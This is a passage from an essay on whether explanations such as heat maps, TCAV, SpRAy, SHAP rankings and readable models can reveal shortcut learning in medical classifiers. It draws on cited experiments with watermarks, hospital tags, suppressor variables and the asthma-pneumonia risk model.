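The cause-for-concern scores are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that heat maps fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. For hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. This is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the faulty and sound networks' maps differed a good deal even when the image had no tag. If nothing in the maps could alert a user, these scores should have been high.

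However, a user normally has only one network and no sound one to compare it with. Two maps can also look different without either looking wrong. Nor is it clear how similar the maps of two sound networks would be. With some of the methods Arun and colleagues tested, merely retraining a network changed its maps a great deal, so the low cause-for-concern scores may partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

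Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that such scores are too hard to interpret. When they applied the cause-for-concern measure to artificial heat maps, it gave 0.996 for pure noise and 0.991 for maps that exposed the shortcut as clearly as possible, so it hardly distinguished a useless method from an ideal one. Adebayo and colleagues put the similarity of two random images near 0, so the two teams' numbers are not comparable.

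They instead replaced the human user with a second classifier, which received a heat map and decided whether the network behind it was faulty. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. An accuracy of 50% would mean it had found no useful information in the maps.

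This approach is closely related to the likelihood ratio. For the best possible classifier, the average error in bits is

loss = 1 − D

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the faulty networks' maps differ from the sound networks' maps as a group. If both kinds of network produce every map equally often, *D* is 0 and each map has a likelihood ratio of 1. If they never produce the same map, *D* is 1 and a single map settles the question. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of *D*, because real classifiers are rarely good enough for the equation to hold.

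With Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one set of shapes and between 99% and 100% on the other. On the second set, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. A person could not recognise any sign of the fault in the maps of these images.

So heat maps can contain strong evidence of a shortcut even when people looking at them can't use that evidence. This is good evidence against the claim that the information isn't there, but the classifier would not help a hospital much. It learned from 140 networks for the same task, half of which had the shortcut it then had to detect. Anyone who could assemble those networks would already know which shortcut to worry about, and could test for it by adding the signal to some images, as the spurious score does. A more useful test would be whether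 a classifier trained on some shortcuts can detect others.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The horse example is persuasive because the heat map highlighted the watermark and the watermark predicted the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested all of them on all three. The average AUCs were:

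| Watermarks in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark predicted the answer and worst when it no longer did. The networks in the second row had seen just as many watermarks but did about equally well with or without them. A useful explanation method should produce different maps for the two groups.

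Clark and colleagues made maps with five methods, including LRP with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by that of all the pixels in the image. The ratio was around 1 for images without a watermark and around 2 for images with one, whichever version the network was trained on.

The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% or 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by the training version to between 8% and 31%. But these networks' maps gave the watermark more importance than the faulty networks' maps did, which is the opposite of what would help someone detect a shortcut.

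The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, as some maps had in the randomisation tests. Clark and colleagues then reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them did about as well. Yet with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding a watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. These methods had apparently given the watermark much of its importance because it was bright.

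A second experiment used pictures of animals and vehicles that had been lightened or darkened throughout. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness the brighter the test picture was, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

If the ratios in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a share of 3% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60 for telling the groups apart. A check based on the ratio would then flag about 57% of the networks with the shortcut and 43% of those without it.

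Clark and colleagues tested only one common type of network, on small pictures of pets, with each method's default settings. They didn't control the rest of the picture, so the cats and dogs may have received at least as much importance as the watermarks. They also dropped the plus and minus signs of the attributions, which might have shown the watermark counting towards "dog" in the faulty networks and towards neither animal in the others.

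Some of the importance that the maps gave the watermark may also have been accurate. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the pictures had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. The networks trained on uninformative watermarks may have used those pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture, which would make the watermark a suppressor variable. In both cases, a map that highlights the watermark could be perfectly faithful to the network and still not show whether the network relies on a shortcut.

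Lapuschkin and colleagues may well have been right that the model used the watermark to recognise horses. But if their map would have looked much the same for a network that didn't use it, most of the evidence came from the watermark being more common in horse images than in others. The same doubt applies to X-rays. Hospital tags and metal tokens are small, bright and sharp-edged, so some methods would probably highlight them even for networks that ignore them.

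### Repairs and direct tests

Test results can also fail to reveal shortcuts, because test data from the same source as the training data usually contain the same shortcuts. Delzer and Bender trained a network to find breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in tint. In the training data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network got 99% of the validation images right, because they followed the same pattern. On a test set where tint and cancer were unrelated, it got 55% right overall and only 9% right in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

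They then compared five ways of repairing such networks. The three that use explanations generally did better than the two that don't, and the most consistent was one based on counterfactuals. In this method, a program alters an image until the network's answer changes, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, the program might change the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark in the corner bolder while leaving the mouth unchanged. The altered picture is then added to the training data with its original label, which trains the network not to rely on the watermark.

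In one version of the smiling task, this raised the average accuracy across groups from 51% to 80%. The method had the highest average in six of nine comparisons, although it didn't change this average in one version of the tissue task. Another network, trained on unbiased data, stood in for the expert, so the results don't show how well a real pathologist would do.

With counterfactuals, the expert doesn't have to guess which feature of a highlighted region mattered. The other four repair methods could be used only if it was known which images contained the shortcut, and grouping similar heat maps to find those images worked reliably only for the simplest shortcut. The evidence that a repair had worked also came from testing the network on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer.

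Researchers can look for shortcuts without an explanation, and even without suspecting a particular shortcut, by removing the part of the input that should matter. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs on chest X-rays did not change the performance of some COVID-19 models, so those models must have been using something outside the lungs.

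Jouaiti and Ma did something similar with speech recordings that researchers use to train models for detecting depression, Parkinson's disease and other conditions. They kept only the parts in which nobody was speaking. In one dataset, the task is to recognise people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. With one common set of sound features, models trained on the silent parts had an F1 score of 0.90, against 0.82 for the full recordings. (The F1 score combines a model's sensitivity with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

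They also calculated Shapley values for the dysarthria models. The most important features related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its position as well as on the speaker. This was a useful warning, and they equalised the loudness of the recordings and trained the models again. The Shapley values then pointed to features of the voice. But models trained on silence still scored 0.92, so someone who relied on the new Shapley values alone might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

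The dataset has only 15 speakers, about three of whom were in the test set, so the exact scores don't mean much. They also don't prove that the model trained on full recordings used whatever distinguished the silent parts. But they do show that a model's explanation can list sensible features even when its training data contain a strong shortcut.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that a model relies on a shortcut. A radiologist looks at some of its heat maps, and this check flags 60% of models with a shortcut and 40% of models without one. Suppose also that there is a much stronger check, which flags 95% and 5%. For 1,000 such models, the expected results are:

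| | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with a shortcut | 180 | 285 |
| Flagged, without a shortcut | 280 | 35 |
| Cleared, with a shortcut | 120 | 15 |
| Cleared, without a shortcut | 420 | 665 |
| Chance of a shortcut after a flag | 39% | 89% |
| Chance of a shortcut after a clean result | 22% | 2% |

A clean result from the weak check lowers the probability from 30% to 22%, which would rarely change a hospital's decision. After a clean result from the strong check, the hospital could reasonably stop worrying about the shortcuts the check covers. The rates are invented, but those for the weak check are slightly better than the 57% and 43% estimated from Clark and colleagues' figures.

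Looking at more heat maps doesn't necessarily help, because maps of the same model tend to fail together. If the shortcut is a blur that nobody can recognise in a map, every map will look clean. Twenty clean maps are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each were an independent check.

Adding a suspected shortcut's signal to images and counting the changed outputs could come close to the strong check. Once a hospital has done this, heat maps add little evidence. If the two checks err independently, a flag from the strong check means an 89% chance of a shortcut, and a flag from the heat maps as well raises that to 92%. Heat maps are more useful beforehand, when the hospital is deciding what to test. A radiologist who notices a highlighted tag can paste the same tag on a hundred other X-rays and count how many of the model's outputs change.

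## What global explanations add

A local explanation describes one output, but a model's reliability depends on its outputs for thousands of patients. Global explanations cover a whole population, so they can show how widespread a problem is. If a heat map for one film highlights a hospital's tag, a global method might show whether the tag affects the model's output for one film in a thousand or one in five.

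But global explanations, like local ones, usually don't use patient outcomes. Averaging can therefore describe the model better without showing how often it is right.

### Averages and surrogates

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for blood pressure, the software sets every patient's blood pressure to 120, leaves their other data alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for 130, 140 and so on. For a value *a* and *n* patients, the height of the curve is

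PD(a) = (1/n) Σ f(a, other features of patient i)

The main problem is correlated features. In the two-finding example, half of all patients had both findings and half had neither. Setting A to "present" for everyone gives an average risk of (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45, and setting it to "absent" gives (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so the plot rises by 0.30. But the 0.3 and the 0.2 are outputs for patients with only one finding, who don't exist in this population. If the model gave 0.9 instead of 0.3 for A alone, its outputs for real patients would not change, but the plot would rise by 0.60.

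Another common method averages the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all patients and ranks the features by the result. This can hide a feature that affects only a small group. Suppose the organ-allocation algorithm subtracts 0.1 from the score of anyone who drives a red sports car, and one patient in a thousand drives one. The SHAP value is about −0.1 for those drivers and 0.0001 for everyone else, so the average absolute value is about 0.0002. A feature that typically moves scores by 0.01 would rank far above it. An explanation of a driver's own score would show the penalty clearly.

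A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to an opaque model's outputs over a whole population. LIME fits one around a single input instead. Developers judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original, but high agreement can come entirely from common cases. If a pneumonia model flags 2% of X-rays, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 98% of the time and explains none of the flags. A better surrogate could still disagree with the model about most patients with a rare condition, and these may be the patients for whom a clinician most wants an explanation.

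### Testing for a concept

Radiologists think in terms of drains and opacities, not pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test called TCAV that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept of the user's choice. To test a pneumonia network for "hospital tag", a user would do the following:

1. Collect some X-rays with a tag and a random set of other X-rays. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images for a concept.
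2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, *f(x)*, of the neurons in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, is the *concept activation vector*.
4. For each pneumonia film *x*, calculate how fast the pneumonia score *h* rises as the activations move in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

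The TCAV score is the share of pneumonia films for which *S(x)* is positive. Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with many random sets, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of *S(x)*, so it would be 1 whether a tag slightly raised the model's output for every film or determined every output.

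TCAV's biggest limitation is that the user has to name the concept to test, as Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted tags showed. For example, a user would not discover through TCAV that a model relies on blurred backgrounds without first thinking to test for blur.

A vector may not capture the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because pictures of CEOs often include suits. A vector for "chest drain" might also capture other things that are common in X-rays of very ill patients. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, so the test can give conflicting results, and that a vector can depend on where the concept appeared in the example images. If every example tag was in the top left corner,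 the test might miss a network's reliance on tags in the bottom right.

### Combining heat maps

Heat maps don't require anyone to choose a concept, but someone has to look at them. Averaging them can destroy the information about which features the network uses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its heat maps highlights the centre of the image.

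Their method, SpRAy, instead makes an LRP map for every image, shrinks the maps to the same size and clusters those with heat in similar places. A person then examines the few most distinct clusters. For the classifier that relied on a photographer's watermark, SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other surroundings, and two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the watermark.

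With SpRAy, the researchers also found that a neural network was recognising some aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. They had missed this when they looked through the maps by hand. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, like the sky. When the researchers changed how they padded the pictures, the network's outputs changed considerably.

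Results from the same neural network partly address Clark and colleagues' concern that the map in the horse example might have highlighted the watermark anyway. The network's maps of horse pictures highlighted the horse and rider, and cutting out the watermark barely affected its outputs. The classifier that relied on the watermark was an older type of model, so the comparison is less clean than one between two networks that differ only in their training data. But in this case, the maps did distinguish a model that used the watermark from one that didn't.

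These individual discoveries don't show how many shortcuts SpRAy misses. It may miss many, because grouping heat maps worked reliably only for the simplest shortcut in Delzer and Bender's experiments.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy groups maps by position, so a watermark that appears in different places ends up in several clusters. Their Segment Attribution Tables instead group results by named parts of the image, such as "eyes" or "mane". A separate program outlines these parts in each image, and the table gives each part's average importance over all the images.

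To test the tables, they trained networks to tell zebras from horses after adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra pictures. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once about 15% of the zebras in the training set had it, but at that point it hardly showed in the usual test results. Even at 25%, a network's accuracy on watermarked and clean test pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points, although the gap grew to 50 points as the share increased.

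The tables therefore revealed the shortcut earlier than accuracy did, but Hinns and Martens had themselves put "watermark" on the list of parts. A user who didn't suspect a watermark might have no row for it. The small gap in accuracy also means the shortcut had made little difference so far. Watermarks on horses might have caused more errors, but the watermarked test set apparently had them only on zebras, since a network that relied only on the watermark classified every picture correctly.

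*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that can work even if nobody could recognise the shortcut in an image. OSCAR can check whether a model that detects a disease relies on features related to the patient's sex. It compares three networks: the one being tested, one that predicts sex, and one that detects the disease but was trained on balanced data, in which sex and disease were roughly unrelated. For each network, it ranks the regions of every image by importance and takes each region's median rank across the images. It then calculates how strongly the tested network's ranks correlate with the sex-predicting network's ranks, after removing what the balanced network's ranks can explain.

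In one experiment, the tested networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 10,000 X-rays. Nearly all the patients with fluid were women, and nearly all the others were men. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 for the X-rays, 0.89 in a similar experiment with brain scans, and between 0.85 and 0.97 in one with photographs of faces. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlations for X-rays fell towards zero, as they should.

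These are correlations, not detection rates. To use OSCAR as a test, a hospital would need a cut-off and an estimate of how often sound models exceed it. It would also have to suspect in advance that the model relies on sex, and know each patient's sex. With that information, it could measure accuracy for each combination of sex and disease instead. When Achara and colleagues did this, one of their X-ray networks correctly classified only 26% of patients in its worst group, which made the problem obvious.

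OSCAR adds a map of the regions that may be responsible. Adjusting the weight of these regions raised the worst group's accuracy from 21% to 75% for one of the face networks, but only from 26% to 30% for the X-ray network.

All three methods depend on the quality of the maps they combine. In image experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, five attribution methods performed close to chance at predicting how changing individual pixels would affect a network's output. Combining thousands of maps may cancel out random errors, but not an error that all the maps share, such as a tendency to highlight anything bright.

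### Rankings that change with retraining

Global rankings have a further problem when features contain much the same information. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They define three desirable properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature is more important in the model.
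- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if the *Rashomon property* holds. A group of correlated features has this property if, for any two features in the group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is.

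Suppose two of the features are the perimeter and the area of the cell nuclei in a breast sample. Model *f* gives more importance to perimeter, and model *f′* gives more to area. Now suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two above the other, say perimeter above area. Because it is stable, it must also rank perimeter higher for *f′*. But to be faithful to *f′*, it must rank area higher, which is a contradiction. Ranking area higher at the start leads to the same contradiction with *f*.

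The proof, which was also checked in the proof language Lean, applies to any kind of model that has the Rashomon property. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee the property. The problem arises when features are correlated and about equally useful. In a breast cancer dataset, two features with a correlation of 0.82 swapped places in the importance ranking in only 2% of comparisons between retrained models, because one was clearly more important.

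("Complete" has a different meaning in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues say that this earlier theorem shows completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties.)

The paper makes further assumptions to estimate how large the imbalance between two features will be. One estimate is for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the dominant one should have 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. This assumes that the trees split on each feature as often as a particular formula predicts, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. For a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The theorem doesn't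 need these assumptions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect it.

Caraker and colleagues measured how common unstable rankings are by training 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of its models ranked some pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in one order and at least three ranked the same pair in the other. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features and 12 of the 34 with fewer.

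The paper's introduction describes this result as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure whether the most important feature changed. The survey counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of features was unstable, including pairs of minor features, so datasets with more features had more chances to be counted. Six of the nine "healthcare-related" datasets were also unstable, but one of the nine was about software defects and another was about biodegradable chemicals.

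### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train about 25 models that differ only in their random seeds, and to average each feature's importance over them. In one test with artificial data, this reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. It helped less with the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, whose correlation was 0.98:

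| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of swapping places | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero is less impressive than it looks. There were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was presumably the same average. The paper also gives a formula for the number of models, *M*, needed to keep the rate below 5%:

M ≥ 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the average difference between the two features' importance, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so determining their order requires about 120 models. If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to determine their order. Caraker and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting such features as tied.

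### Whether instability counts against the model

An unstable ranking is often not a reason to distrust a model. Suppose that swapping perimeter and area would leave every statistical relationship in the data the same. Swapping these two inputs of a model then produces another model with the opposite ranking and, as Caraker and colleagues prove, exactly the same expected error. Both models are equally reliable, so ranking perimeter above area is no evidence about reliability.

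The instability doesn't show that the explanation is wrong about its own model, either. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data and found that 87% of the pairs of features were unstable. When they calculated SHAP values 20 times for a single network, using a different random sample of patients each time, only 11% of the pairs were unstable. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from real differences between the networks. It would be a mistake to treat one network's ranking as a fact about breast cancer, or about every network the same training could have produced.

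If retrained models disagreed about which *patients* had cancer, that would be a better reason for distrust. A hospital can check this by comparing the models' outputs, without using explanations.

The average over 25 other models may be the wrong explanation for a hospital that has already installed a model, because it describes what the training procedure tends to produce. Clinicians receive outputs from only one model, and its ranking can matter when conditions change. If new laboratory software measures area differently, a model that depends mostly on area may get much worse, while one that depends mostly on perimeter may hardly change, even if the two had identical test results beforehand. The hospital could use the installed model's own ranking to decide which measurement to check first, even though retraining can change that ranking.

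### Circuits inside a network

Some researchers try to describe what happens inside a neural network in much more detail than a ranking or a heat map can. They look for *circuits*, which are groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable step, such as combining edges into an outline. To check a proposed circuit, they alter or switch off parts of it and see whether the output changes as expected.

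This check matters because a network can contain information that it barely uses. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a patient's sex from an inner layer of their X-ray networks. For one type of network, the classifier's AUC was nearly the same whether the network had been trained on unbalanced data (0.924) or balanced data (0.909), yet the network trained on balanced data was far more accurate for its worst group.

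A well-tested circuit could be more faithful than a heat map, and could show which feature in a highlighted region the network used. It might also help researchers predict outputs for kinds of X-ray that no test set contains. But it would still only describe the model. Suppose researchers traced every step by which a network detects a hazy area and gives the X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9. They would know why the score was high, but not whether nine out of ten such patients have pneumonia, because fluid, bleeding and tumours can also look hazy on an X-ray.

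## From medically plausible features to a reliable model

Suppose that an explanation is perfectly faithful, so that whenever a heat map is centred on the lungs, the output did depend on the lungs. In the formula for the likelihood ratio, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, which leaves

LR = p / q

Here *p* is the probability that a reliable model depends on medically sensible features, and *q* is the same probability for an unreliable model. If an explanation shows an implausible feature instead, the ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − q).

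With the values invented earlier, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, a sensible feature multiplies the odds that the model is reliable by 1.8, and an implausible one multiplies them by 0.2. Starting from even odds, the first raises the probability of reliability to 64% and the second lowers it to 17%. An implausible feature is stronger evidence than a sensible one here, because many unreliable models also use sensible features.

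### Why sensible features might keep working

A hospital's tag predicts pneumonia because of local habits, which differ between hospitals. A lung opacity predicts it because infected lungs fill with fluid, which happens everywhere. A model that depends on opacities should therefore keep working in hospitals where a model that depends on tags fails. This is the best argument for treating plausible explanations as evidence of reliability, and it responds to a real worry about whether medical models generalise. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the opacity of these models is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that they do.

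The argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that medically plausible features have the same relation to disease everywhere, that a model using them has learned this relation, and that these features are enough for accurate predictions.

An opacity can be stronger evidence of pneumonia on one ward than on another, even if pneumonia affects the lungs in the same way on both. Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia in any hospital have an opacity, and that 20% of the patients on each of two wards have pneumonia. On the first ward, 10% of the patients without pneumonia also have an opacity, so two-thirds of the patients with an opacity have pneumonia. The second ward treats heart failure, which can also fill the lungs with fluid, and 40% of its patients without pneumonia have an opacity. Only one-third of the patients with an opacity on that ward have pneumonia.

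*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about skin cancer. If two populations have different skin tones, a symptom whose appearance varies with skin tone may predict the disease differently in each. A model that uses only the causes of skin cancer avoids this problem. But it also ignores every symptom, so it might perform about equally across populations without performing well.

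In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and other areas, each with data from several domains. For each task, they picked out the features that cause the outcome. In every task, models with all the available features were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models' accuracy did not fall any less in new domains, either.

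*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features related to the outcome differently across domains, while some of the non-causal features were stable. If so, the results are less evidence against using stable features than against assuming that causal features are stable. But a radiologist who trusts a model because its features are medically plausible needs that assumption, since medical training teaches which features are sensible but much less about which will stay stable between two particular hospitals.

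The study also applies imperfectly to radiology, because the signs of disease in an X-ray are effects of the disease, not causes. Sensible features may still protect against large differences between populations. In their analysis of linear models, Kostin and colleagues find that causal knowledge is most useful when the two populations differ greatly. They also find that a small amount of labelled data from the new population can be used to choose among several candidate models, as long as the candidates differ enough. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between the candidates' average squared errors in the new population.

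### The right feature, used wrongly

When a heat map highlights a kidney, clinicians still have to guess which feature the model used there. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) calls this the *interpretability gap*.

An explanation that named the feature would close part of this gap, but the model could still use the right feature badly. For example, one model might flag an X-ray when its widest opacity exceeds 2 centimetres, and another only when it exceeds 5 centimetres. If 80 of 100 patients with pneumonia have an opacity wider than 2 centimetres and 30 have one wider than 5, the first model misses 20 patients and the second misses 70, even though both depend only on the width of the opacity.

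Even if an explanation also stated the limit, the radiologist would have to know which limit is best, and that usually requires comparing limits on patients whose diagnoses are known. Doctors can often say whether a finding should raise or lower a risk, but rarely by exactly how much. The breast MRI network is a real example of this kind of failure. Its maps often highlighted the lesion, but its diagnoses were often wrong.

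In tables of patient data, a model can learn something from a feature that the feature's name doesn't suggest. Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) is a sensible predictor of death from pneumonia because it rises when the kidneys are failing. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a risk model to pneumonia data in which most patients had a BUN of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Part of what it learned from BUN was therefore the doctors' judgement, and BUN would not carry that information in a hospital that tested everyone.

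*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its clinical predictors of an injury were only modestly informative individually, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.81. The combined model's AUC came from differences in which measurements were missing for patients with and without the injury. A list of the model's most important features could still have looked medically sound.

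### Features that cancel noise

Reliable models can also depend on features that no doctor would choose, such as the patient's age, the suppressor variable in the blood pressure example. In an image, a suppressor can look just like a shortcut.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with a very simple case that Haufe and colleagues also use in a slightly different form. One input contains a signal plus noise, and the other contains only the noise. As a medical version, let the inputs be the brightness of a lung and the brightness of an empty corner of the X-ray, both measured from their averages. Pneumonia adds 1 to the brightness of the lung, and its absence subtracts 1. The exposure of the film adds 1 to both areas or subtracts 1 from both, whether or not the patient is ill. The four combinations are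 equally common:

| Patient | Exposure | Lung | Corner | Lung − corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| No pneumonia | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No pneumonia | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The corner's brightness alone doesn't help predict pneumonia, because half the patients have pneumonia whether the corner is bright or dark. A model that uses only the lung's brightness is right for at most three-quarters of patients, since a brightness of 0 is equally common with and without pneumonia. A model that subtracts the corner's brightness from the lung's is right every time.

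The patient in the second row has a score of 1. The marginal SHAP value is 1 × 0 = 0 for the lung and −1 × −1 = 1 for the corner, so a faithful explanation of a perfect model attributes the whole score to an empty corner of the film. A radiologist might understandably take this for a shortcut, but removing the corner would lower the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

A deletion test would not clear up the misunderstanding, because deleting the corner makes the predictions worse and the test would confirm that the corner matters. A simpler model would not help either, since this one consists of two weights that anyone can read. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models can't be interpreted without knowing how their training data arose.

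Unlike a metal token that serves as a shortcut, the corner is not associated with pneumonia in the training data, so the data can be used to tell the two apart. Pattern, a method that Haufe and colleagues recommend, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In this example, the covariance is 1 for the lung and 0 for the corner, so the corner gets no importance.

That doesn't make the corner safe to use. If a new machine made the corner's brightness vary independently of the lung's exposure, the model would be right for only 75% of patients. Using the corner to cancel noise also depends on a relation that may not hold at another hospital.

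Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, but they don't estimate how many reliable models use one. That proportion affects how much an implausible feature should count against a model. If *p* were 0.7 instead of 0.9, an implausible feature would multiply the odds of reliability by 0.6 instead of 0.2.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explanations. The best counterargument comes from the pneumonia data with the missing BUN results.

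In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

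*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk by Caruana, describes how the team showed the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often directly to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

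Testing the model on patient records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care, and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for these patients will be accurate on held-out patients from the same hospitals. It will probably be accurate at outside hospitals too, because they also treat these patients intensively. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital relies on it to send these patients home. A trial could have revealed this, but only by putting patients in danger.

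In slides from 2022, Caruana says that such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die with their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone wants to know what would happen without that care. The model is reliable for the insurer's task but dangerous for the doctor's, and the test data measure only how well it does the insurer's task.

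The team rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but people could see that weight and change it. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same thing and worried more about what else they might have learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home.

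This case shows how valuable it can be to see what a model has learned, but the team didn't use a post-hoc explanation. The rule system was readable by design. So was the model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to data on 14,199 of the patients, which has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* covers a pair of features. These functions are the model itself, so they are necessarily faithful to it. Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy in this case. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a common opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

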